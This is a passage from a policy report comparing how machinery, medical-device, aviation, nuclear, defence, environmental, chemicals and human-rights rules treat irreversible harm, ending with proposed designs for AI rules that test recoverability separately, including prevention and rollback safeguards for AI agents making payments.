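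Checking that a control reaches its required level is easier than checking that the graph chose the right level. Wieland tells designers to look up manufacturers' safety data for each component. For most designs, they must also score at least 65 points on a checklist of protections against failures with a common cause. A machine's accident record is weaker evidence about the graph, since training, inspections and physical guards also affect how many people get hurt. The graph is also not the only method available. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), from Germany's accident insurers, explains the standard and possible methods of risk assessment.

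### Medical software

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the four classes in the EU Medical Device Regulation as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Manufacturers can sell most class I software without an outside assessment. For classes IIa and IIb, an outside assessor usually checks the technical documents for a sample of devices, and for class III the assessor checks them for every device.

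Rule 11 covers software. Its current wording, as reproduced by the consultancy Johner Institute, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in a person's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or "an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health".

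This is an override rule because the possibility of permanent harm is enough to put software in the highest class. The word "may" sets no minimum probability, so on a plain reading the medical tool belongs in class III even though it deafens only one patient in 100,000. If its worst error caused months of illness followed by a full recovery, it would belong in class IIb. Its tier under the AI Act would be the same in both cases.

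The weakness of such a rule is that almost any diagnostic program could contribute to a death if enough people used it. If assessors took "may" literally, they would put much ordinary software in class III, but Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) reports that most medical software has ended up in class IIa. Official guidance helps explain this, because it also bases the class on how critical the patient's situation is and how much the software influences treatment.

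In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding similar conditions to the rule itself. The table compares the current wording with the proposed text in the Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025).

| Class | Current Rule 11 | Proposed Rule 11 |
|---|---|---|
| III | Decisions may cause death or irreversible deterioration | A critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration |
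| IIb | Decisions may cause serious deterioration or surgery | A serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery, or software that drives treatment in a critical situation |
| IIa | Other software that informs diagnosis or treatment | A non-serious situation, or software that drives treatment in a serious situation or informs it in a critical or serious one |
| I | Most other software | Other software with a clinical benefit |

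Under the proposal, permanent harm would no longer be enough to put a tool in class III, and the situation would also have to be critical. Suppose the medical tool recommends antibiotic doses for an infection that is unpleasant but not dangerous. An overdose could deafen the patient, but the tool might fall in class IIb or even IIa. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the "risk" comes from the disease or from a software error. If it comes from the disease, software for mild illnesses could never reach class III, however much permanent damage its errors might do.

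A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high. Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie expects the new rule to allow some software into class I, but warns that it leaves too much room for interpretation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues that almost all medical software would still be in class IIa or higher. The rule's text supports the second view, because critical, serious and non-serious situations all appear under the higher classes, and it is hard to see what remains for class I.

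None of these changes is law yet, so the current Rule 11 still applies. The Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), says national governments needed to do more work before agreeing on a position, and that several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. Parliament's health committee has since adopted its own position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which has an interest in the outcome because it represents German testing organisations, objected that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then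 agree on a text.

The evidence on how well the rule works is indirect. The European Commission evaluated the device regulations and found that they had strengthened safety and performance, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It also warned that burdensome requirements may lead manufacturers to stop supplying devices, which can harm patients too. Because the evaluation covered the regulations as a whole, it can't show whether putting software in class III has prevented any permanent injuries.

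### Aircraft

Aviation regulators set a limit on how likely a failure may be, and the limit gets stricter as the consequences get worse. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aeroplanes, gives these approximate limits:

| Failure condition | Possible effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
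| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophic one. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". Suppose a supplier calculates that a valve will jam only once in 100 billion flight hours, but a jam would crash the aeroplane. The valve is a hundred times more reliable than the numerical limit requires, but the design still breaks the rule. The manufacturer has to add a backup or change the system so that the aeroplane can survive a jammed valve.

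This condition replaces an untestable claim with testable ones. Running one valve for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. But if two independent valves each fail on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. A laboratory running 100 valves at once would reach 100,000 combined hours in about six weeks. A precise estimate would take longer but is feasible.

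The multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two computers running the same faulty program would fail together, so the second would not protect against that fault. A backup can also break without anyone noticing. Manufacturers should eliminate such hidden failures where practical, and otherwise limit how long they can last. One acceptable method is to keep the failure rate, multiplied by the time a failure could go unnoticed, at or below 1 in 1,000.

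The rule has exceptions. Designers can ignore a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but they cannot use a probability calculation to show this. They also don't normally have to consider a single failure occurring together with extremely remote operating or weather conditions.

The billion-hour figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours, assumed that an aeroplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. Starting with a total limit avoids approving many small risks without adding them up.

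The expected number of accidents still grows with the number of hours flown. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would fly 90 million hours. If each aeroplane had 100 possible catastrophic failures, all with probabilities exactly at the limit, we would expect nine accidents. The FAA stresses that its limits are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows that a failure can occur.

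The aviation rules don't mention irreversibility. Permanently blinding one passenger would probably count as hazardous, and the rules could allow a single failure to cause that injury if the failure was rare enough. The number of deaths determines whether the single-failure rule applies. When it does, no single failure may cause the outcome, however rare that failure is.

According to the FAA, experience in service shows that combining single-failure design, judgement and numerical limits achieves acceptable safety. But the FAA is assessing its own method, and its assessment doesn't separate the effect of the single-failure rule from everything else that keeps aeroplanes safe.

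The rule also depends on engineers recognising which failures are catastrophic. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor. Boeing had rated unintended activation of this software as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. The single-failure rule therefore didn't apply, and the software could rely on one sensor. The 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise clearly documenting failures and how quickly pilots respond to them.

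### Nuclear plants

Designers of new nuclear plants have to "practically eliminate" accidents that could cause an early or large radioactive release. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* explains how.

A release is early if it happens too fast for measures such as evacuation to be fully effective. It is large if authorities couldn't deal with it through measures limited in time and area. After a large release, people might be unable to return home for decades. Recoverability therefore affects which accidents the rule covers, although the rule doesn't rate it separately. Covering both early and large releases resembles OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion for choosing risks.

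According to the IAEA, the designer can address each sequence of events that could lead to such a release by showing either that it is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The physics of the reactor can help show this. In some reactors, for example, power falls as the temperature rises, which limits how far a surge in power can go.

A frequency limit can accept an accident sequence that practical elimination would reject. Suppose a regulator allows a large release at most once in a million years per reactor, and a designer identifies two sequences that could cause one, each with a best estimate of once in ten million years. The first estimate comes from long records of pump and valve failures. The second depends on a disputed model of how molten fuel reacts with water, and some experts think the true frequency could be a thousand times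 higher. If the regulator looks only at the best estimates, both sequences pass easily. Under practical elimination, the second fails because nobody can be highly confident in its estimate. The designer has to find better evidence or change the plant so that molten fuel can't reach the water.

This addresses a problem raised by Ord and colleagues: a very small probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Western European regulators have also said a designer can't claim practical elimination just because a sequence falls below a general cut-off probability. But numbers still matter, because "extremely unlikely" is a judgement about probability, and regulators can disagree about how much confidence is enough.

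Practical elimination is an override rule in the sense that neither benefits nor good results elsewhere in the plant can offset an accident on the list. But it protects only against accident sequences that someone has thought of. It is also harder to apply to external hazards, since no design can make a severe earthquake impossible.

Operating experience can't confirm that the rule works. To be 95% confident that large releases happen less than once in ten million reactor-years, regulators would need about 30 million reactor-years without one. The world's reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The case for practical elimination therefore depends mainly on physical arguments and on experiments with parts of the plant.

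### US defence

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, mentions irreversibility more explicitly than the aviation rules do, but gives it less influence. US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* sets out how to assess hazards in weapons, vehicles and other military systems, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to September 2023. Briefing slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, reproduce its severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could have any one of the effects listed there. The two highest are:

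| Effect | Catastrophic | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Death or permanent total disability | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital |
| Environment | Irreversible significant impact | Reversible significant impact |
| Financial loss | More than $10 million | $1 million to $10 million |

Irreversibility alone decides which of the two categories environmental damage falls into, but it has less effect on how injuries are classified. A soldier who loses a hand is in the same category as three soldiers who spend a week in hospital and recover.

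A matrix then combines the severity category with a probability level to give a rating of high, serious, medium or low, according to slides from NDIA (2014). The table shows how the matrix treats three kinds of environmental damage.

| Probability level | Irreversible significant damage | Reversible significant damage | Reversible moderate damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious |
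| Probable | High | High | Serious |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Suppose a leak from a fuel store at one site would permanently ruin an aquifer, while a leak at another would pollute a river that recovers within a few years. If engineers judge both leaks improbable, both get a medium rating. Irreversibility changes the rating only for leaks judged occasional or remote, so it makes no difference for the rarest harms.

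The assessor records the category and probability behind each rating, so a reader can still see that the harm from one leak would be permanent. But the rating usually determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, so the two leaks would need the same level of approval.

The standard has some protection against this. An improbable catastrophe is never rated as low risk, and engineers should try to eliminate a hazard before settling for reducing its risk. As NDIA notes, a programme can also change the definitions or the matrix with formal approval. It could therefore give irreversible damage a serious risk rating at every probability level. It is hard to tell from accident records how often the standard matrix leads to a bad decision, because an improbable accident may not happen during a programme's lifetime even if the rating was wrong.

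### Failure records and stable designs

These rules come from fields that often have better data about failures than AI does. Factories use the same kinds of switches and valves for decades, and manufacturers can test thousands of them. An AI developer usually can't look up a model's hourly rate of dangerous failures, because the rate depends on what people ask the model to do.

Aviation's other advantage is that its designs are more stable. The FAA sometimes accepts an earlier system's good service record as evidence about a new one, but only if their designs and operating conditions are closely similar. The maker of a complex system has to show this rigorously for every relevant attribute. AI companies often replace their models within months, and a new version can behave differently on the same task, so the earlier version's record would rarely meet the FAA's condition.

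Engineers already rely less on failure rates when they assess ordinary software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers use a disciplined development process to find errors, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more severe. It also considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. MIL-STD-882E has a separate matrix for software that replaces probability with how much control the software has. Software that can cause a death without anyone being able to intervene gets the most thorough analysis and testing, even if nobody can estimate how often it will fail.

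The engineering rules also differ in how much data they need. A machine designer can work out that a blade causes permanent injuries without failure records, but needs those records to show that the controls meet level e.

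## How do environmental, chemicals and human rights rules treat lasting harm?

Environmental regulators, like machine designers, can sometimes tell that a harm would last without knowing how likely it is. For example, a laboratory can measure how slowly a chemical breaks down even if nobody knows how likely it is to cause disease. Several environmental and human rights rules therefore consider permanence separately from probability. Their requirements for permanent harms range from an extra heading in a report to a ban on the activity.

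### The Rio Declaration

The best-known rule of this kind is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", so irreversible damage can meet the condition even if it isn't serious in other ways. The principle also sets no minimum probability. But it only rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, and doesn't specify what governments should do. Since the measures have to be cost-effective, someone still has to judge how much protection is worth paying for.

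A court can apply the precautionary principle without blocking every project that people fear will cause permanent harm. In the Australian case *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006), residents of a Sydney suburb worried about radiation from a proposed mobile phone mast. The judge, Brian Preston, held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. If both conditions are met, the developer has to show that the threat is negligible. The mast's emissions would have been far below the national safety limit, so Preston found no threat of serious or irreversible damage and the principle did not apply.

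### Deciding which projects need an assessment

The EU's law on environmental impact assessment, *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), always requires a full study for some projects, such as motorways and nuclear power stations. Others, such as wind farms, need one only if they are likely to have significant effects, which national authorities can decide case by case or by setting thresholds, such as a minimum area.

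Annex III lists what they have to consider. *Selection Criteria Referred to in Article 4(3)*, as amended in 2014, has eight criteria for a project's potential impact. One is probability, and another is the "expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility of the impact". The rest include the size of the area and population affected, the intensity of the impact, and whether anyone could effectively reduce it.

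An official therefore considers reversibility separately from probability and doesn't multiply the two. An unlikely but irreversible impact can be enough to require a study. But the criteria have no weights, so the official can also accept that damage would be permanent and still decide that no study is needed. The authority must give its main reasons under the relevant criteria, so critics can at least challenge them.

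Thresholds can let projects bypass this process. Under the directive, member states don't have to examine projects below their thresholds individually, although they should consider the Annex III criteria when setting the thresholds. Ireland once required assessments for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken an earlier version of the law by considering only the size of projects and not their nature or location. The court noted that no peat extraction project in Ireland had ever been assessed, even though mechanised digging was steadily destroying bogs of conservation importance. Bogs can take thousands of years to form, so many small, unassessed projects had together caused a lasting loss.

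Assessments usually cost little, around 1% of a project's budget or less by the European Commission's estimates. But they only guarantee that the authority considers the damage before deciding, and the authority can still approve a project that destroys a bog.

### Disclosure in US law

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to address irreversibility separately from other environmental effects. An agency that proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment must publish a detailed statement. Under the current text, published by the US Department of Energy (2025), the statement must cover foreseeable effects, alternatives, and "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". Agencies commonly use "irreversible" for permanent losses, such as mined ore or an extinct species, and "irretrievable" for losses that last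 only while the land or resource is being used, such as timber that can't grow while a road is there.

*North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980) describes the environmental impact statement for an oil and gas lease sale in Alaska. The statement had one section on unavoidable harm and another on irreversible commitments of resources, so readers could find the permanent losses without working them out from a combined score.

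In 2023, Congress narrowed this duty from all "resources" to federal ones. If an agency approves a pipeline that would destroy a privately owned wetland, it still has to describe the foreseeable damage, but it can leave the wetland out of the section on irreversible commitments. Congress also limited the effects that agencies must consider to "reasonably foreseeable" ones and set deadlines for finishing the statements. According to a legal analysis co-written by Spies, the changes to the scope of review largely restate existing regulations and principles.

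From 1986, one of those regulations required agencies with incomplete information to count catastrophic impacts as reasonably foreseeable "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, including this one, in 2025. Agencies can keep a similar rule in their own procedures, but the 2023 law doesn't require them to.

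In 1989 the Supreme Court said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the act doesn't stop an agency from approving a harmful project if it has studied the effects. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental impact statement should cover. It also held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells that would use the railway. The decision probably makes a thin discussion of irreversible commitments harder to challenge, though it wasn't based on the clause about them.

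Critics say that these reviews take too long. The Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Defenders reply that very few projects need one. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an estimate that full statements made up less than 1% of NEPA reviews, while about 95% of actions fell into categories exempt from detailed study. In a study of some 41,000 Forest Service decisions, the legal scholar John Ruple and his colleagues attributed many delays to staff shortages and unstable budgets rather than to the law. None of these figures shows how much disclosing irreversible commitments adds to a review, and that disclosure is usually a short part of the statement.

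### Prohibition in US law

The Endangered Species Act requires more than disclosure. A federal agency whose project may affect a protected species must consult wildlife officials, who advise on whether the project would threaten the species' survival. During the consultation, neither the agency nor a permit applicant may make an irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that would rule out reasonable alternatives, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act and Habitat Conservation Plans*.

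Congress added this rule in 1978, after a dispute over the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The government had spent more than $100 million and almost finished the dam when the Supreme Court stopped the project to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Officials had kept building after they learned of the danger, so complying with the law meant losing nearly everything they had spent. Congress exempted the dam from the law in 1979.

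Section 7(d) protects quasi-option value by requiring the agency to keep its choices open until the consultation ends. Suppose an agency wants to build a road through a valley where a rare frog may live. It can survey the route and draw up plans while it consults, but it can't start blasting if that would rule out a route that is safer for the frog.

| | NEPA | Section 7(d) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A major federal action with significant environmental effects | Consultation about a protected species |
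| Effect of an irreversible commitment | The agency must disclose it | The agency must not make it if it rules out reasonable alternatives |
| How long the duty lasts | Until the agency completes its review | Until consultation ends |
| Can the project go ahead afterwards? | Yes, even if it causes permanent damage | Yes, if it complies with the Act's other rules or gets an exemption |

The ban in the *Endangered Species Act of 1973* doesn't depend on a calculation of how likely a species is to die out. But it doesn't apply to species that officials have only proposed for protection, so a little-studied species could suffer permanent damage before officials list it.

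Agencies and courts have disagreed about what counts as irreversible. In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1996, on Justia), the Forest Service argued that it could decide for itself whether cattle grazing could continue during consultation about the effects on fish. In an earlier case between the same parties (also on Justia), a trial court had agreed with the agency that certain timber, grazing and road projects were not irreversible commitments, but the appeals court treated timber sales as irreversible in themselves.

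Oil and gas leases are harder to classify because a lease disturbs no land by itself. A brief by the US Department of Justice (1988) raised the question of whether an agency could consult in stages, as long as it finished before any irreversible commitment. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that, under NEPA, a lease that let officials forbid all surface activity was not an irreversible commitment, but a lease that gave the company a right to drill somewhere on the land was. The test was therefore whether officials could still say no, and they can lose that power years before any physical damage.

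The evidence suggests that consultation rarely stops a project. Malcom and Li (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2015) examined more than 88,000 consultations recorded by the Fish and Wildlife Service over about seven years. In those cases, the service never stopped a project or required extensive changes because of the danger to a species. Informal consultations took a median of 13 days, and formal ones 62 days. Defenders can cite these figures as proof that consultation places little burden on projects, while critics of weak enforcement can use them to question how much protection the species received. The study can't resolve this dispute, since agencies may have changed harmful plans before or during consultation.

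### Chemicals that do not break down

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, treats some substances as a serious concern because they last, even if nobody has shown that they are poisonous. European Commission (2011) describes two groups that the EU can add to its list of substances requiring authorisation: persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances, and very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) substances. Bioaccumulative substances build up in living things.

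Persistence has a numerical test. A substance's half-life is the time it takes for half of it to break down. To count as very persistent, a substance needs a half-life of more than 60 days in water, or more than 180 days in soil or sediment. The main criteria for the two groups compare as follows:

| | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
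| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Concentration in aquatic species compared with the water | Over 2,000 times | Over 5,000 times |
| Evidence of toxicity | Necessary | Unnecessary |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds the limit in any one of the environments. Substances can qualify as very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) without proof of toxicity, but they must meet mostly stricter tests of how long they last and how much they build up in living things.

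A substance with a half-life of 180 days in soil is far from permanent. If a factory releases one tonne of it a year, the amount in the soil levels off at about 0.7 tonnes, and three-quarters of that disappears within a year after the releases stop. If the half-life were 50 years, about 25 tonnes would build up over 30 years of releases, and half of that would remain 50 years after they stopped. If scientists then discovered that the substance causes cancer, banning it would do little for anyone already exposed. Persistence serves as a proxy for irreversibility because it determines how long contamination lasts, and laboratories can measure it before anyone knows what harm the substance causes.

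REACH assesses these substances separately for a related reason. According to Annex I, nobody can assess their long-term effects and estimate long-term exposure reliably enough. The law therefore relies on something easier to measure than risk.

The classification also affects how a company can get permission to use a substance. For many dangerous substances on the authorisation list, the company can show that it adequately controls the risk. For a PBT or vPvB substance, it must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Permanence therefore still affects whether officials allow a use, although it doesn't automatically rule the use out.

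Scientists and regulators can disagree about whether a persistent substance is dangerous enough to restrict. In 2011 a board of scientists appointed by the Canadian government concluded that D5, a silicone compound used in cosmetics, posed no danger to the environment because it would not build up to harmful levels. The EU treated D5 as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and has restricted it in wash-off products such as shampoo since 2020. Manufacturers challenged the EU's approach in court and lost. EU companies paid to reformulate products, perhaps for little environmental benefit, but if the board was wrong, Canada may discover the harm when it can no longer remove the substance.

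Other critics think the tests catch too few substances. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, objected that the original bioaccumulation test considered only how much of a substance aquatic species absorb from water, and so missed substances that build up in mammals through their food. Under the current text, reproduced in ReachOnline's *Annex XIII*, assessors must use expert judgement and weigh all the relevant evidence, which makes the test less rigid but less predictable.

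The tests can also miss substances that last but don't build up in living things. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, seemed ideal because they were stable and barely toxic. Their stability let them reach the upper atmosphere, where they destroyed ozone, yet they would not have met the bioaccumulation test. In 2019 the chemist Ian Cousins and colleagues argued that high persistence alone should be enough to regulate a substance, since scientists can't foresee every way it might do harm. But some materials are useful because they last, and most lasting materials never cause a disaster.

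Umweltbundesamt (2023) studied persistent substances that are also mobile, meaning that they travel easily through water and can reach drinking supplies. It identified 343 that met its criteria. Another 421 chemical structures were persistent and mobile, but there was no firm conclusion that they were toxic. A regulator who requires proof of toxicity would not yet restrict any of the 421, including any that later prove harmful.

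### Matching the type of risk to a strategy

In 1998 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the German government, proposed a scheme that covers all kinds of environmental risk. The social scientists Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed it in a 2002 article. They rate probability and the extent of damage, but also seven other features:

- how uncertain the estimates are
- how widely the damage spreads
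- how long it persists
- whether people can restore the earlier state
- how long the damage takes to appear
- how unfairly the risks and benefits fall on different people
- how much public conflict the risk causes

Persistence and reversibility have separate ratings because a long-lasting harm can still be reversible. An oil spill may foul a coast for decades if nobody cleans it up, but a clean-up could restore the coast within two years.

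The ratings place a risk in one of six classes rather than adding up to a score. The council named the classes after figures in Greek mythology, and each class has a suitable strategy.

| Class | Main features | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low probability, very high damage | Nuclear power | Reduce the risk using scientific estimates |
| Cyclops | High damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes | Reduce the risk using scientific estimates |
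| Pythia | Uncertain probability and damage | Some uses of genetic engineering | Precaution |
| Pandora | Widespread, persistent and irreversible damage, with uncertain effects | Persistent organic pollutants | Precaution |
| Cassandra | High probability and damage, but a long delay | Climate change | Public discussion |
| Medusa | Low probability and damage, but great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion |

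For the Pandora class of risks, precaution means developing substitutes and containing the hazard even before anyone can estimate the damage. This avoids the main fault of a risk matrix, because a low or unknown probability can't by itself make a persistent pollutant look acceptable.

But rating reversibility separately doesn't guarantee that irreversible risks are treated differently. The medical tool's injuries are irreversible, but they don't spread and their probability is roughly known, so it wouldn't belong in the Pandora class. The general-purpose model might fit Damocles, Cyclops or Pythia, depending on how confident assessors are in their estimates. Irreversibility has a clear effect on a risk's class mainly when the damage is also widespread and persistent.

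The classes overlap too. Parts of climate change are irreversible, but the long delay before its effects appear puts it in the Cassandra class. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, combine the longer list of features with discussion of such judgements between experts and the people affected. This makes the judgements more legitimate, but it takes longer, and two groups could reach different answers. Governments have used the scheme as advice rather than law, so there is little evidence about whether it leads to better decisions than a matrix.

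### When delay makes a harm permanent

The definition of severity in the United Nations guide comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The three factors are "scale, scope and irremediable character", where scale is how grave a harm is and scope is how many people it affects. One factor can be enough to make a harm severe, even if the harm rates low on another.

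Under Principle 24, companies that can't address every harm at once should begin with those that are most severe or that a delayed response would make impossible to remedy. The second condition covers harms that can still be remedied today. The guide gives the example of workers whom a company has unfairly dismissed. If the company takes too long to respond, they may have to move away to find other jobs, which makes it harder to give them their old jobs back.

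Suppose the benefits-triage tool has wrongly delayed 1,000 payments, and twenty of the affected families will be evicted next week. All the delays look alike in the office's records, and a caseworker could correct any of them. Under Principle 24, the office should help those twenty families first, because it may be unable to restore what they lose once they are evicted. A single rating of "reversible" for the whole tool would give the office no reason to put them first.

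The guide also limits the use of probability more clearly than any AI tier does. A company can't give a severe potential harm lower priority just because it is unlikely. Whether the harm could be remedied must be a key factor in any decision to postpone action. A manufacturer of the medical tool could therefore not put off dealing with the risk of deafness just because it would affect one patient in 100,000.

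Critics of the AI Act object to ranking rights violations, and the same objection applies here. The guide's answer is that the ranking only sets the order in which a company acts, and the company remains responsible for every harm. Backer (2026) similarly presents prioritisation as an alternative to balancing. A company that balances may decide that a benefit to some people justifies a harm to others, while a company that prioritises still has to deal with the harm. This answer is less convincing when a company has so many urgent problems that it never gets to the less urgent ones.

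The bigger weakness is enforcement. The principles aren't binding, and Steptoe (2026) notes that no court has yet determined the standard of care companies owe in such cases, though Steptoe considers the principles the best candidate. When the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark examined about 230 large companies in 2020, nearly half scored no points for identifying and addressing their human rights risks.

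The EU made part of this approach binding in its 2024 directive on corporate due diligence. The directive's definition of a severe impact considers whether the harm is irreversible and how far people or the environment can be restored "within a reasonable period of time". However, companies that can't address every impact at once must prioritise by severity and likelihood, so a low probability can again lower the priority of a permanent harm. EU lawmakers have since restricted the directive to the largest companies and postponed it until 2029, mainly to reduce costs for business.

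### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies the UN's concept of severity to AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. HUDERIA is a voluntary method that governments and companies can use to assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The method has four parts. The organisation first analyses the system's context and possible harms, then consults the people affected, assesses the risks in detail, and plans how to reduce them. In the first and third parts, it considers each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope includes how long the effects last as well as how many people they reach, so duration and reversibility are separate here, as in the German scheme.

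HUDERIA covers recoverability in more detail than the other AI rules. Assessors consider how much effort returning people to a similar or equivalent situation would take, and whether some groups would find recovery harder. For the benefits tool, they might find that a month's delay is a nuisance for an applicant with savings but leads to debt or eviction for one without. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, records one answer about reversibility for the whole system.

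The plan for reducing risks can first seek to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the people affected, and to compensate them only if the other options aren't possible or effective. Organisations that have to set priorities can also consider which harms a delay would make harder to reverse, as under Principle 24.

But HUDERIA doesn't specify how to combine the four variables. Suppose an agency scores each from 1 to 4, averages scale, scope and reversibility to get severity, and multiplies severity by probability, for a maximum of 16. Changing a harm from fully reversible to irreversible raises its severity by 1, which adds 4 points to the result if the harm is very common but only 1 if it is very rare. So even with its own score, reversibility would affect the result least for the rarest harms, which are the hardest to learn about in advance.

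HUDERIA also allows matrices and rules without numbers, so an agency could avoid this problem. Under its guidance, assessors should consider grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many, which would help the medical tool's patients. HUDERIA's flexibility makes it easier to fit into different legal systems, but also means that two agencies could follow it correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

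A more serious gap comes at the end of the first part, where the organisation can stop if the harms it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". The hospital regulator could identify permanent deafness as a possible harm, record it as irreversible, and then end the assessment before reaching the detailed questions about recovery, because the deafness would happen only once in 100,000 uses. The UN guide's limit on the use of probability would not allow this.

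HUDERIA is too new for there to be evidence of its effects. The Council of Europe's governments approved the method in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later, with some others still to come. An organisation that uses HUDERIA can close the gap now by adopting the UN's rule in its own procedure and never ending an assessment of a severe, irreversible harm only because the harm is unlikely.

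## How could an AI rule test recoverability separately?

To avoid the gap in HUDERIA, a rule has to attach a fixed consequence to the answer about whether a harm is recoverable. There are at least five ways to do so. Two of them, a separate axis for recoverability and an override rule, affect a system's tier. Three others apply whatever the tier, and require companies to build the system without single points of failure, release it in stages and run it with a check before each action.

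| Design | Question for the assessor | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Separate axis | How far, how fast and at what cost could the people harmed return to their earlier situation? | The developer must justify any rating better than "irreversible" |
| Override rule | Could the system cause a serious irreversible harm? | The regulator must show a route to the harm, and the developer must then show that it has closed the route |
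| Ban on single points of failure | Could one failure cause an irreversible harm on its own? | The developer must show that its safeguards fail independently |
| Staged release | Can the developer withdraw the system, and how quickly? | The developer must show this before each expansion |
| Check before each action | Can anyone undo this particular step? | The company running the AI agent must show that someone can |

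### Why irreversible harm needs its own test

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that regulators can't rely on monitoring and quick corrections when harm is irreversible. That approach would be enough if people could always repair harm afterwards. Both researchers work at the US Federal Reserve, but their paper is preliminary and doesn't represent the Fed's views.

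One analysis of AI agents, which take actions such as making payments instead of only giving answers, splits the financial harm an agent can do into a recoverable part and an irreversible part, such as an external transfer that nobody can reverse. A company has three kinds of protection. Review catches harmful actions, rollback undoes their effects, and prevention makes a type of action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send such transfers.

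In their example, the company wants its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. Under the worst attack scenario, just over 0.59% of sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that 1% is at least $29,700, however much the company spends on review and rollback. To meet its limit, the company has to make about 99% of these transfers impossible.

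The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each type of harm is a sum of separate losses, and a given level of protection reduces each loss by a fixed proportion.
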